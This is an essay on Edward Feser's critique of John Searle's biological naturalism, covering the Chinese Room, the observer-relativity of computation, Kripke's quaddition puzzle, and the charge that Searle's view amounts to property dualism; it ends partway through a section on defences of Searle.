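# Edward Feser's critique of John Searle's biological naturalism

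## Searle's theory of consciousness and Feser's interest in it

John Searle (1932–2025) was an American philosopher of language and mind who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, for sixty years. He is best known for arguing that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program. He also argued that brain processes cause conscious states and that those states are themselves features of the brain, a theory he named biological naturalism. Edward Feser, an American philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, accepts much of Searle's criticism of other theories of the mind but rejects biological naturalism. He considers it a kind of dualism, which divides reality into the mental and the physical, although Searle denied for decades that his theory was dualist.

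### Feser's debt to Searle

Feser began as an admirer of Searle. As an undergraduate, he took it for granted that mental activity was just brain activity. In *The road from atheism* (2012), he recalls that Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) changed his mind and convinced him that the standard materialist theories were hopeless. Searle was a naturalist, someone who holds that the natural world is all there is. Feser was then an atheist and a naturalist too, so Searle's example helped him give up materialism without feeling that he had abandoned naturalism.

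Searle's own theory never convinced Feser, who thought it "a riff on property dualism", the view that brains have mental properties that do not reduce to their physical ones. For some years he looked elsewhere for a naturalistic account, mainly in the work of Bertrand Russell and the economist F. A. Hayek, who had also written a book on the mind. Then, while teaching courses on the existence of God in the late 1990s, he began to take Aquinas's metaphysics seriously, and by the end of 2001 he had returned to the Catholic Church. His naturalism had weakened by then, partly because even Searle, whom he greatly admired, seemed to have no plausible positive alternative to materialism.

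Feser's admiration for Searle lasted. In an obituary post, *John Searle (1932-2025)*, Feser (2025) lists four of Searle's books as especially formative and says he modeled his own philosophical prose mainly on Searle's. He met Searle several times and, with Steven Postrel, interviewed him for *Reason* magazine.

The written dispute spans over three decades. *The Rediscovery of the Mind* set out biological naturalism at length, and several philosophers concluded that it was a form of property dualism. Sepetyi (2019), in *John Searle's Naturalism*, lists Thomas Nagel, David Chalmers, Max Velmans and Feser. Searle answered the charge in *Why I am not a property dualist* (2002, reprinted in his 2008 collection), and Feser replied in 2004 with "Why Searle Is a Property Dualist". Five years later, in a post linking to that paper, *Searle and property dualism*, Feser (2009) wrote that Searle's arguments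 are correct and do entail dualism. His 2016 article on computation, "From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again", appeared in the journal *Nova et Vetera*. Feser (2017), in *Science, computers, and Aristotle*, gives its thesis as the claim that computational notions make sense in natural science only if an Aristotelian philosophy of nature is correct. He discussed Searle again in the book *Immortal Souls* (2024) and in *The Common Sense of John Searle*, an appreciation published in the magazine *First Things* in December 2025. In the appreciation, he writes that Searle sounds like a materialist when he stresses how continuous human beings are with the rest of nature, and like a dualist when, more often, he stresses how different the mind is from everything else in nature.

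### The claims of biological naturalism

Searle divided the mind-body problem into a philosophical part, which he thought easy, and a scientific part, which he thought very hard. His answer to the philosophical part combines four claims:

- Conscious states are real.
- Processes among neurons cause them.
- They are features of the brain, and not some further thing that the brain gives off.
- They have effects of their own, including effects on behaviour.

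Searle (2000), in *Consciousness*, defines consciousness in an ordinary sense, as inner, qualitative, subjective states of sentience or awareness. These states begin when a person wakes from dreamless sleep and continue until the person falls asleep again, goes into a coma or dies. Dreams also count as conscious states. Tasting beer feels like something, and it feels different from hearing Beethoven's Ninth. Searle did not think he could prove to a determined sceptic that such states exist, because they would share no premises to argue from. He thought that a theory is reduced to absurdity if it implies that nobody is conscious.

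Searle's claim that the brain causes consciousness is empirical. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, he says that the nervous system converts every stimulus into rates of neuron firing, and that these rates cause the smell of a flower or a thought about a theorem in geometry. He allowed that the working unit might turn out to be a column of neurons or a whole array of them, but he was firm that something in the brain causes consciousness. He did not count ignorance of the mechanism as an objection, since a century earlier many people had found it just as mysterious that chemistry could account for life. His 2000 article describes a possible test. Researchers look for the neural events that accompany consciousness, then find out whether a subject who loses those events loses consciousness, and whether inducing them in an unconscious subject restores it.

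Searle says that the brain causes conscious states and that these states are features of the brain. This may seem odd, since fire causes smoke and smoke is a separate thing from fire. Searle replies that the small parts of a system often cause features of the system as a whole. His favourite example is water. The behaviour of H₂O molecules, rolling around on one another, causes the water to be liquid, yet liquidity is a condition the molecules are in collectively, not a second substance added to them. The same molecules locked into a lattice form ice, which is solid. No single molecule is wet, and Searle thinks it is equally pointless to look for the single neuron that is thinking about one's grandmother. He also compares consciousness to digestion, which takes place in the same organs whose chemical processes cause it, the stomach and the rest of the digestive tract. Searle admitted that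 all such analogies are imperfect.

Searle also specified what kind of "emergence" he meant. Some features of a whole, such as a stone's weight, follow from the arrangement of its parts alone. Others, such as solidity, have to be explained by how the parts interact, and Searle put consciousness in this group. He rejected a stronger kind of emergence, in which a feature such as consciousness, once it has emerged, has powers that the interactions of the parts cannot explain. He could think of nothing in nature that works this way.

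Searle argued that consciousness can have effects even if it adds no powers to those of the neurons, so he denied that his view led to epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness does nothing. He again relied on different levels of description. One of his examples, which the philosopher Dallas Willard recounts in *Non-Reductive and Non-Eliminative Physicalism?*, is a pot of water boiling on a stove. The water boils because somebody lit the flame under it, and also because its molecules are moving fast enough to overcome the pressure of the air. In the 2002 paper, which is also available in an authorised Portuguese translation (2014), *Por que eu não sou um dualista de propriedades*, he used the piston of a car engine. The piston's solidity has no powers beyond those of its molecules, but it still has effects, since a piston made of butter would not work.

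Anil Seth and others now use the name "biological naturalism" for the view that consciousness requires some property of living things, such as the continual regeneration of their own material. Schwitzgebel (2026) surveys this newer use in *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness*. Searle's theory is instead about how consciousness relates to the brains that cause it, and he allowed that people might one day build conscious artefacts.

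### Causal and ontological reduction

Searle held that consciousness is causally reducible but ontologically irreducible, and the dispute over dualism depends on this distinction. *The Rediscovery of the Mind* includes both among five senses of "reduction". A causal reduction shows that the causal powers of one thing fully explain the existence and powers of another. An ontological reduction shows that a thing is nothing but something else, as a gene is nothing but a stretch of DNA.

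In the history of science, a causal reduction has usually led to an ontological one. For example, people once understood heat by how it feels. Physicists then found that the motion of molecules causes this feeling, along with other effects such as a rise in pressure. They redefined heat as the kinetic energy of the molecules and treated the feeling as one of its effects on people. Heat in this sense would exist even if nobody could feel it. Searle insists that this redefinition was not a further discovery. All the facts were known before anyone said that heat is "nothing but" molecular motion, and that statement follows from the new definition. The sensation of warmth still exists just as it did before.

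When someone is in pain, patterns of neuron firing in the thalamus and other regions of the brain cause the unpleasant sensation the person feels. Searle accepts a causal reduction of pain, in which the firing accounts for the pain and for everything the pain does. But saying that the pain is nothing but the firing leaves out the sensation, which is what makes it a pain.

Searle called this argument "ludicrously simple and quite decisive". He found it in Nagel, who asked what it is like to be a bat, and in Frank Jackson. In Jackson's version, someone who had never felt pain could know all its neurophysiology and still not know what pain is. In a third version, Saul Kripke argued that if a pain were identical to a pattern of neurons firing, neither could possibly occur without the other, and he thought one clearly could.

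Searle says that people could redefine pain as physicists redefined heat, by using the word "pain" for the neural activity that causes the sensation. Pain in this new sense would reduce to neural activity, but the sensation itself would remain unreduced, just as the feeling of warmth did. This hardly matters for heat, because people are mostly interested in its underlying cause, whereas their interest in pain is in the sensation. A redefinition works by separating the reality of a thing from the way it appears, and for a conscious state the appearance is the reality.

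Searle held that consciousness has a first-person ontology, where "ontology" means a way of existing. A pain exists only when a person or animal feels it, whereas mountains and molecules can exist without anyone experiencing them. He concluded that a pain cannot be identical with anything that exists independently of experience. He distinguished this from a point about knowledge. A claim is objective in the sense that matters to science if people can settle it without relying on their own feelings or attitudes, and many claims about pain meet that test, such as those in neurology textbooks about its causes and treatment.

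Searle thought that the irreducibility of consciousness has no deep consequences. In his view, consciousness cannot be reduced the way heat can because of what people want their definitions to pick out, and this is not evidence of a second realm of being. His critics doubt this step. A point about definitions may explain why nobody bothers to redefine pain, but the argument Searle took from Nagel, Jackson and Kripke was about what exists. According to that argument, felt pain has features that the firing of neurons lacks.

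### The rival positions and their vocabulary

Searle held that his theory was not a form of materialism, eliminativism, property dualism or substance dualism. Materialism is the view that everything real is physical, so mental states must be physical states or depend entirely on how physical things are organised. Eliminativists think that some or all mental states, as people ordinarily understand them, do not exist. Paul Churchland, for instance, treated everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a theory that is probably false. Property dualists think that all things are physical, but that some also have mental properties that cannot be reduced to physical ones. Substance dualists, such as René Descartes in the seventeenth century and the neurobiologist John Eccles in the twentieth, think that the mind is a separate, non-physical thing. Searle wrote in The New York Review of Books that Eccles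 believed God attaches the soul to the fetus at about three weeks.

Searle agreed with materialists that the universe consists of physical particles in fields of force, and with dualists that conscious states are real and ontologically irreducible. But he thought each side added something false. Materialists, he said, end up denying that consciousness exists. Many of them would reject that description, since they say that pains exist and are states of the brain. Searle answered that what they call pain is no longer the felt, subjective state. Dualists, in his view, end up placing consciousness outside the ordinary physical world, which makes its relation to the brain impossible to explain.

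Searle objected that modern philosophers inherited "mental" and "physical" as opposites, so that calling a state mental seems already to imply that it is not physical. He traced this habit to Descartes, who divided reality into mind and matter when science seemed to threaten religion. The division left the soul to the church and the material world to the scientists. Searle thought it fairly harmless at the time, but it led to the idea that natural science should not study conscious experience. Anyone who keeps the opposition must either explain away how a pain feels or place the pain outside nature. Searle wanted to say that consciousness is a mental "and therefore physical" property of the brain, and he complained that the old vocabulary makes this sound like a contradiction.

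In the 2002 paper Searle went further and denied that there is any fixed number of basic categories. The world contains electromagnetism and consciousness, but also falling interest rates, points scored in football games and election results in Florida. Searle thought the question of whether the election results are mental or physical had no interesting answer, because people sort things into kinds for their own purposes and can do it in as many ways as they like.

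Feser also traces much of the mind-body problem to the seventeenth century, but he does not think a change of vocabulary will solve it. In his view, modern philosophers gave up an Aristotelian understanding of matter and mind along with the rest of medieval philosophy, and Searle never seriously questioned the conception of nature that replaced it.

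## Searle's arguments about computers and how far Feser accepts them

Searle made two arguments against computationalism, the view that the mind is, or works as, a program that the brain runs. In the first, the Chinese Room of 1980, he argued that following a program is not enough for understanding. In the second, about ten years later, he argued that an object is a computer only because people use or interpret it as one, so no scientist could discover that the brain is a computer. Feser accepts the first argument outright. He does not share Searle's conception of nature, but he thinks that anyone who does share it cannot answer the second argument.

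In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle also separated three questions. He denied that the mind is a program but accepted that a computer could simulate what the brain does, just as it can simulate a storm without producing one. He thought the third question, whether the brain is a digital computer, had no clear meaning.

### The Chinese Room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes against the rulebook and passes back the symbols it prescribes. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. A computer running the same rules as a program would only be doing what he does, so the program would not make it understand Chinese either.

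The argument has three premises:

1. A program consists entirely of formal rules, which sort symbols by their shape and not by their meaning.
2. Minds have contents. A thought is about something.
3. Following formal rules is not enough to give symbols a meaning.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to have a mind.

In *Can Computers Think?*, Searle illustrates the second premise with thoughts about Kansas City, a cold beer and a fall in interest rates. He argues that even if these thoughts came to him as strings of symbols, the strings would need a meaning to be about those things. He considers the third premise a simple logical truth and uses the Chinese room story to make it vivid.

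The best-known objection is the systems reply. Its proponents argue that the man in the room is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese. They attribute understanding to the whole system, which includes the rulebook, the symbols and the notes he makes as he works. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, outdoors. He would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

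Defenders of the reply can say that the memorised program would support a second mind in the same head, one that understands Chinese while the English speaker does not. Searle's answer does not rule this out unless the third premise has already been established. But the only evidence for the second mind is the fluent answers, and the dispute is about whether such answers are evidence of understanding.

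Another way to resist the third premise is to say that meaning just is a pattern of associations among symbols, as a critic who blogs as Stablecross does in *Notes on Feser's "From Aristotle..."*. On this account, the chain of associations ends in sense impressions. Searle had considered a similar proposal, in which engineers put the computer in a robot with cameras. He replied that the camera signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols he could not read.

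The thought experiment lets the room perform at any level, so improvements in AI do not by themselves settle whether the argument succeeds. Feser relies on this point in his December 2025 essay in First Things. Alan Turing had proposed that if a machine's answers were indistinguishable from a person's, we would have every reason to call it intelligent. Feser says that Searle rebutted this. In Feser's view, mimicry does not become understanding "no matter how convincing" it is, and computers can only ever simulate intelligence. The article *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, in Catholic World Report, makes a related point about definitions. A miner who defines gold as "a yellow metal" cannot use that definition to show that he has found gold rather than pyrite.

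Searle regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, so he accepted that machines can think. He argued against the claim that a program alone could produce thought.

### Whether anything is a computer in itself

The Chinese Room takes for granted that the computer has symbols and asks whether they mean anything to it. Searle's later argument, as Endicott explains in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996), concerns whether a machine really has symbols in the first place. The philosopher John Preston says that it therefore concedes less to computationalism than the Chinese Room does. Searle reasons as follows:

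1. Textbooks define computation as the manipulation of symbols.
2. Physics alone does not make anything a symbol. A mark or a voltage is a symbol only if someone uses or interprets it as one.
3. So computation is observer-relative. People assign it to physical processes and do not discover it in them.
4. Therefore, nobody could discover that the brain is intrinsically a digital computer.

Searle thought the question of whether the brain is a computer was as ill-defined as whether it is an abacus or a book, so he avoided calling the claim false. Feser explains the point in the First Things essay by comparing computers with chairs. Trees and bacteria occur naturally, but nothing is a chair until people treat it as one. If the same is true of computers, the brain counts as computer hardware only because minds interpret it that way, so explaining the mind by that interpretation would be circular.

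Searle also explained why the circle is easy to miss. An engineer explains what a calculator does by referring to the physics of its circuits and to the people who read its display. A brain has no such user, but Searle thought that computational theories of the mind tacitly rely on one, a homunculus or little person in the head who reads the symbols.

The most serious objection is that a system's causal structure fixes what it computes, whether or not anyone is observing it. This improves on a looser standard that Schweizer describes, under which a physical system performs a computation if its states can be paired with the computation's states so that the transitions match. That standard is very easy to meet. A stone warming in the sun passes from one state to another, and someone could label the first "2 + 3" and the second "5". Searle claimed on similar grounds that the wall behind him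 was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in its molecules would match the program's structure.

David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must not only match one sequence of events but also have parts that would have behaved differently, in the right way, if the input had been different. A calculator meets this condition, but the stone does not, because nothing about it would have produced "6" from "2 + 3 + 1". One reader of Feser's 2017 blog post made the case with a robot whose movements depend on the voltages in its memory but not on the path of each atom there. Anyone who studied the robot could find this out, and it would be true even if nobody did.

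This rules out the stone and probably the wall. Searle accepted that a stricter definition might exclude such cases, but he did not think it addressed the main problem, which is what makes a state a symbol at all. Feser defends him on this point in the 2016 article. In passages that Stablecross quotes, Feser grants that a system needs a certain physical structure to carry out a given computation but denies that the structure is sufficient. If evolution produced something shaped like a chair, it would not be a chair, and the same holds for something that resembles a symbol.

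Much therefore depends on what computationalists need "computation" to mean. If it means a certain kind of causal organisation, the brain may well have it, and neuroscientists can find out whether it does. If it means handling symbols like those in a sentence, a system that meets Chalmers's conditions does not obviously compute. Philosophers have not settled this. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, lists the objectivity of computation among the questions still in dispute, while Miłkowski, in *Why Think That the Brain Is Not a Computer?*, argues that nearly all the popular objections to the claim that the brain is a computer either misread it or are wrong.

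### Addition and "quaddition"

Feser strengthens Searle's second argument with an example from Saul Kripke. In *Kripke contra computationalism*, Feser (2012) explains it using an article by Jeff Buechner, who drew on Kripke's unpublished lectures. Kripke invented a function called "quus". If x and y are both below 57, x quus y equals x plus y. Otherwise it equals 5.

Suppose a machine has only ever handled numbers below 57. It has printed 50 for 20 and 30, and 112 for 56 and 56. Both results are correct for addition and for "quaddition", which gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone then enters 68 and 57. An adding machine should print 125 and a quadding machine should print 5, but nothing in the machine's record shows which it is. Testing it on larger numbers doesn't settle the question, because every machine has some number above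 which it has never calculated, and another version of quaddition could differ from addition above that number.

Kripke points out that when most people say the machine has broken down because it prints 5, they assume it was supposed to add. A melted component that would be a fault in an adding machine might be what produces the right answer in a quadding machine, where 125 would be the error. It does not help to say that the machine would have printed 125 if it had been working properly, because this again assumes that its program is addition.

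Several programmers objected in the comments on Feser's post that a machine's wiring, not just its record of outputs, determines which function it computes. Stablecross makes the same objection to the 2016 article. Adding and quadding require different wiring, the argument goes, so an engineer can open the machine, trace the circuits and work out what it will do with 68 and 57 before anyone presses a key.

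The engineer can predict the output, but the prediction may not settle which function the machine computes. An eight-bit register can hold the numbers from 0 to 255. If it adds 200 and 100 and drops what does not fit, the result is 44. Everyone who has seen the circuit will agree on that result, but they can still disagree about whether the machine has added and overflowed, or has correctly performed a different operation in which numbers wrap round after 255. The two descriptions fit the same circuit diagram and differ over whether 44 is a mistake, and Kripke argues that physics does not include a standard for mistakes.

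Another of Feser's readers raised a similar problem about labels. A gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high stands for 1, but OR if high stands for 0. Chalmers could reply that the two descriptions pick out the same causal structure, and that this structure is all a theory of the brain needs. One reader answered Kripke more directly, saying that the question is what program a machine *is* running, not what program someone *meant* it to run. That reply is fair if "running a program" refers only to what the machine is disposed to do. It fails if a program is also a standard that the machine can fall short of, and programmers speak that way when they report a bug.

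A programmer could say which function the machine was built to compute, but that information comes from outside the machine, and the brain has no programmer. Feser considers three substitutes. God might have programmed the brain, but then the meaning of people's thoughts would be in God's mind and not in theirs. Natural selection might have favoured one program, but Buechner replies that another would always have had equal survival value. A version of quus that differed from addition only above a trillion would have served early humans just as well. Finally, nature itself might contain purposes, one of which determines which program the brain is running. Buechner has no sympathy for this suggestion, but Feser does, though he warns that materialists can't use it because it gives up their conception of matter.

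One commenter tried to refute Kripke's argument by saying it would be absurd to claim that we can't tell from a cow's physical features whether it is healthy or sick. An Aristotelian can agree with him. If cows are healthy or sick regardless of what anyone thinks, then some natural things have their own standards, which is what Feser wants to show. A materialist who uses the example has to explain those standards in some other way, usually by appeal to natural selection, and must then respond to Buechner.

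### From computation to Aristotle

Feser developed the third possibility in his 2016 article in Nova et Vetera. He argues that Searle's critics have failed to answer the second argument, but that to win, Searle would also have to show that there are no good reasons to think computation is intrinsic to the natural world. Feser thinks there are some. The same issue included a response to Feser by the Dominican Simon Francis Gaine and a paper by Searle on the future of philosophy.

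Feser's main reason is that computational descriptions track what Daniel Dennett calls "real patterns" in nature, according to the abstract of *From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again*, reprinted on the blog Man Without Qualities. Biologists, physicists and neuroscientists regard notions such as information, algorithm and software as essential to their explanations. The genetic code is the obvious example. *Re: Searle: Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a reply to Searle posted at the University of Southampton, cites it as a code that arose by chance, with no author or user.

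So Feser has an argument that nothing in nature computes and evidence that some of it does. He resolves the conflict by rejecting something both sides assume, the mechanistic conception of nature, in which matter has no inherent forms or ends. The resulting argument is short:

1. If nature has no inherent forms or ends, nothing in nature computes, except in the eyes of an observer.
2. Some natural things do compute, whether or not anyone observes them.
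3. Therefore, nature has inherent forms and ends.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Searle would reject the second, because he held that the brain's own workings are neurobiological and involve no information processing. A materialist who believes in computation would reject the first premise and agree with Chalmers that causal structure is enough.

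Feser supports the first premise by arguing that computational language already contains the Aristotelian ideas. A program resembles a form because it is a pattern that organises matter, and an algorithm resembles a process with an end because it is directed at an outcome. Stablecross objects that only algorithms have to finish, and that a computation can run for ever. This does not affect Feser's point, since a process can have a purpose without a last step. Stablecross also calls every logic gate "goal oriented" because it leads from input to output. If a goal is no more than that, a materialist can accept goals in nature, and Feser needs to show that computation requires more.

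The second premise is less secure than Feser's use of Dennett suggests. A pattern can be real and useful for prediction without containing symbols. Searle could accept everything biologists have discovered about DNA and still say that "code" is a convenient description of its chemistry. The people most confident that nature computes often think causal structure is sufficient, so they have no reason to grant the first premise. The argument is strongest against someone who finds Searle's reasoning persuasive but cannot believe that biology's talk of codes and programs is only figurative.

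### The brain and the intellect

In the 2016 article, Feser concludes only that if the brain does compute, nature has inherent forms and ends. Two reviewers summarise his position in the later book *Aristotle's Revenge* (2019) differently. The reviewer in Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2020) reports that Feser largely follows Searle in denying that the brain or the genome runs programs, but defends the existence of natural information. Johnson, the other reviewer, reports that Feser holds that computation is intrinsic to physics. The two summaries are compatible if Feser's denial applies to the brain as materialists conceive of it, and his claim about physics applies to a nature that has ends of its own.

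None of this makes the human intellect a program. Feser counts mental images, such as hearing the word "plus" in one's head, as bodily activity, and holds that only the grasp of abstract concepts is immaterial. He defends that claim with a separate argument, taken from James Ross, in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013). As he summarises it in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* (2017), formal thinking is determinate and no physical process is, so formal thinking is not a physical process. On this argument, a person who adds is definitely adding and not quadding, and no computation in the brain could make this so, even if the brain does compute. An Aristotelian could reject Ross's argument and still accept the one about computation, because forms and ends can exist in nature whether or not thought is immaterial.

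## Why Feser says biological naturalism is property dualism

Searle's critics usually said that his arguments against materialism lead to dualism and so must be wrong. Feser accepts both the arguments and the dualism. He gave his reasons in his 2004 reply to Searle's "Why I Am Not a Property Dualist".

### The argument

Feser starts from a distinction that Searle drew himself, between things that exist only when somebody experiences them and things that exist anyway. Put into steps, the passages of the 2004 paper that Sepetyi quotes amount to this:

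1. Conscious states are irreducibly subjective. A pain exists only when some person or animal feels it.
2. Everything else in nature is objective and exists whether or not anyone experiences it.
3. So nature contains two real classes of properties, and conscious brains have properties of both.
4. Property dualism says no more than this.
5. Therefore, biological naturalism is a form of property dualism.

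Searle can hardly reject the claim that consciousness is subjective, since it is his own doctrine of first-person ontology. He also relied on the contrast between consciousness and the rest of nature. In the 2002 paper, he argued that its first-person ontology prevents consciousness from being reduced to neuron firings, although colour and solidity do reduce to their causes. In his 2004 book *Mind*, he wrote of "two different phenomena", the structures that anyone can study and the conscious experience. The line is quoted in Hodges (2013), *Making Sense of Biological Naturalism*, a doctoral thesis that defends Searle.

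The definition of property dualism is more open to dispute. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle himself asked what property dualism is "other than the view that there are irreducible mental properties". Jaegwon Kim, who wrote extensively on how minds can cause things, thought it was exactly that view. Kim said that Searle answers "a forceful no" when asked whether experiences reduce to features of the brain, and that this answer defines property dualism.

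In 2002 Searle gave a fuller definition of property dualism. On his account, property dualists divide all of reality into two mutually exclusive categories, the mental and the physical, and infer from the irreducibility of consciousness that it is something "over and above" the brain. They add that mental phenomena are properties of a person or animal, not separate objects, and then have to explain how such properties could cause anything. Searle agreed that consciousness is an irreducible feature of the brain, but he rejected the two categories and the inference, and he said that his own view did not face the problem of causation.

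### Searle's three replies

Searle blamed the traditional vocabulary for making his view look dualist. He called the underlying mistake "conceptual dualism", the assumption that whatever is mental cannot be physical. He thought materialists made this assumption too, and called materialism "the finest flower of dualism".

Feser answers that the choice of labels is "a purely semantic issue". He says dualists set the mental apart because they thought it uniquely subjective and irreducible, and Searle agrees with them about that. They did not deduce dualism from an arbitrary definition of "mental" as "non-physical". Sepetyi makes the same point with an invented word. Suppose dualists let Searle use "physical" for everything in nature, and call something "schmysical" if it is ultimately the same sort of thing as what goes on in tables and chairs. They would then say that pain is a non-schmysical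 feature of the brain. Searle would have to agree, so changing the vocabulary does not change what he believes.

Kevin Corcoran thought that Searle's use of "physical" cleared him of the charge of property dualism. If every mental property is also physical, there is only one kind of property, and Searle is a property monist. But this argument works only if "physical" has a broad sense that dualists could also accept. Corcoran himself suggested that "biological property dualism" might be a fitting name for the theory.

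Searle also denied that the world has any fixed number of basic categories. A property dualist can treat his examples, election results and football scores, as mixed cases that depend partly on what people think and partly on marks on ballots or lights on a scoreboard. The distinction between subjective and objective is harder to dismiss, because whether a pain can exist without anyone feeling it does not depend on how people sort things. Feser points out that Searle treats this distinction as real.

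Searle's second defence was that consciousness cannot be anything over and above brain processes, because they entirely account for it. He said that property dualists picture the brain as giving off consciousness the way a boiling pot gives off steam, whereas he considered it a state that the brain is in. Feser replies that Searle calls consciousness "causally reducible" only in the sense that brain processes cause it. Property dualists believe this too, and Feser notes that Searle admits it later in the same paper.

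This reply overlooks part of what Searle meant. He also meant that consciousness has no powers beyond those of the neurons. Some property dualists disagree, because they think conscious decisions have their own effect on what the body does. Searle's claim separates him from these dualists, but not from epiphenomenalists, who also hold that the neurons do all the causing.

Searle also used the phrase "in addition to" inconsistently. In 2002 he italicized it to mark the dualist's mistake of adding an extra feature to the neurobiological ones. But Sepetyi notes that in 2007 Searle used it for his own view, writing that "in addition to the neuron firings" there are subjective conscious states.

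Searle's third defence was that consciousness is a feature of the brain in the way that solidity is a feature of ice. Feser thinks the example counts against Searle. Anyone who understood a complete description of the molecules in an ice cube, including their positions, bonds and movements, could work out that the cube will keep its shape and resist pressure. There is nothing more to its being solid. In Feser's words, solidity "is identical to the configuration the molecules are in" at freezing temperature. Both the molecules and the solidity are objective, so nothing about either prevents us from identifying them.

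According to Searle, an equally complete description of the brain of someone with toothache, covering every neuron, connection and rate of firing, would leave out the pain. He wrote in 2002 that a complete account of the brain's objective features "would not be a description of its first-person subjective features". In *Mind* he went further and said that no third-person description of a physical system entails that the system is conscious. But the description of the molecules does entail that the ice is solid. The comparison therefore fails on the point at issue, whether the higher-level feature is anything more than the parts and their arrangement.

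Colin McGinn, in *Searle on Mind and Brain*, also rejects the comparison. He points out that neurons combine into larger pieces of brain tissue, such as the hypothalamus, but that no known way of combining them produces a thought. He concludes that Searle has at best "a place-holder for a theory" and that dualism remains a threat. Searle could answer that neuroscience is young and may yet find how neurons combine into thoughts, but this would not help against Feser, whose objection allows for a complete account of the neurons and relies on Searle's own statement that the account would omit the pain.

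### The materialist alternative

Searle might seem able to avoid property dualism by no longer insisting that facts about the neurons leave out the feeling of pain, and saying only that consciousness is an ordinary part of biology. In the First Things essay, Feser says this side of Searle could sound like "just another riff on materialism". He calls the position "unstable" because Searle sounds like a dualist at other times.

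The essay does not explain why Searle could not settle on the materialist side, but we can reconstruct the reason from his attacks on materialists. According to Feser, Searle accused Dennett of pretending to explain consciousness while denying that it existed. Searle made a similar charge in 2002 against identity theorists, who say that conscious states just are brain states. He thought that when they called consciousness nothing but a neurobiological process, they meant that consciousness as a qualitative, subjective state does not exist. By this standard, a theory denies consciousness if it keeps the word but allows only things that exist whether or not anyone experiences them.

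In the same passage Searle said that he, too, considered consciousness nothing but a neurobiological process, but he meant something different by this. He argued that consciousness has to be a neurobiological process precisely because it is qualitative and subjective, since brains are the only systems so far known to produce such states.

Searle's position depends on what he means by "neurobiological". If the word covers only objective features, such as the rates at which neurons fire, then he is making the same claim he condemned the identity theorists for making, and by his own standard he is an eliminativist who denies that anyone feels pain. If the word also covers the feeling of pain, then some neurobiological features are subjective and the rest are objective, so Searle still has Feser's two classes of properties under a single name.

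Most materialists would reject Searle's standard and say that identifying pain with a brain state doesn't abolish pain, just as identifying water with H₂O doesn't abolish water. Searle cannot give this answer, because he had argued that the reality of a pain, unlike that of water, consists in how it appears. Dennett was not worried by Searle's talk of irreducible subjectivity, because Searle had also called the irreducibility a trivial result of how people define things. Dennett thought the subjectivity therefore "dissolves under analysis".

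### Whether consciousness causes anything

Sepetyi broadly agrees with Feser and extends the criticism to causation. He says that Searle tries to combine three claims:

- Conscious states do not reduce to physical states.
- The physical world is causally closed, meaning that physical events have only physical causes.
- Conscious states have physical effects.

Almost all other philosophers of mind reject one of these claims. Materialists deny that consciousness is irreducible, dualists who think the mind acts on the body deny causal closure, and epiphenomenalists deny that consciousness has effects.

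Searle used this difficulty against property dualists. When he raises his arm, he said, neurons fire, neurotransmitters cross between cells and muscles contract, and this is enough to account for the movement. If his conscious decision is something further, it seems to contribute nothing, and if it does contribute, the movement has two separate causes, each sufficient without the other. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the usual example is a man killed by two bullets at once. Because overdetermination is possible, the three claims do not strictly contradict each other if causal closure means only that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. But it would be strange if every deliberate movement had two sufficient causes, and Searle took the dilemma as a sign that something was radically wrong with property dualism.

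Kim argued that Searle faces the same problem even when one experience leads to another. Suppose the smell of coffee brings back a memory. On Searle's account, some process in the brain is already sufficient for the memory. If the smell causes it as well, the memory has two sufficient causes, and it is hard to see what the smell adds to the explanation.

Searle answered with his example of the piston. Nobody thinks that the piston's solidity is an extra cause in the engine, added to the piston's molecules. He thought people see a problem with consciousness only because they imagine it as something over and above the neurons.

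Sepetyi replies that Searle has confused causing with constituting. The molecules of a piston constitute its solidity rather than producing it as a separate result, because the piston just is those molecules arranged and bonded in a certain way. Whatever the molecules push, the solid piston pushes. Searle cannot say this about pain, because he holds that neurons cause pain and that pain is not simply their firing. The effects of the firing are therefore not automatically effects of the pain.

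In 2007 Searle tried to put the point in terms of "conscious events", which include both the neurobiology and the experience, and which do have effects. Sepetyi compares this to a red-haired athlete who can lift weights but whose red hair does not contribute to that power. He concludes that Searle is in effect an epiphenomenalist like T. H. Huxley, who compared consciousness to the steam whistle on a locomotive.

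In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle distinguished causal from constitutive dependence but said that only the causal kind matters for the mind-body problem. Sepetyi thinks the constitutive kind is the crucial one, since materialists and dualists can agree that the brain causes consciousness and still disagree about whether the brain constitutes it. If Searle said that neurons constitute pain, pain would have effects in the same way solidity does, but he would have to give up his claim that pain is irreducible. Prata (2023), in *Irredutibilidade ontológica da consciência e dualismo de propriedades no naturalismo biológico*, also traces several incoherences in Searle's theory, especially about mental causation, to irreducibility.

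Property dualism leads to epiphenomenalism only if the physical world is causally closed. Searle said that it obviously is, but this fits badly with his argument in *Rationality in Action* (2001). He argued there that reasons do not force anyone to act, and that an irreducible self has to fill the gap between having reasons and making a decision. Sepetyi calls the result a hybrid of property dualism and substance dualism. He finds it odd that Searle still describes conscious states as states of the brain when they could be states of this self.

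### Two defences of Searle

Northoff and Musholt (2006), in *How can Searle avoid property dualism?*, try to find a position between dualism and materialism. They judge that Searle's own argument is not enough to reach it, so they add the idea of "autoepistemic limitation", which means that nobody can directly experience their own brain as a brain from the first-person perspective. Someone with toothache, for example, feels an ache and not a pattern of firing neurons. People who overlook this limitation tend to draw conclusions about what exists from how they know it. Because the ache does not feel like brain activity, they suppose that it must be something else.

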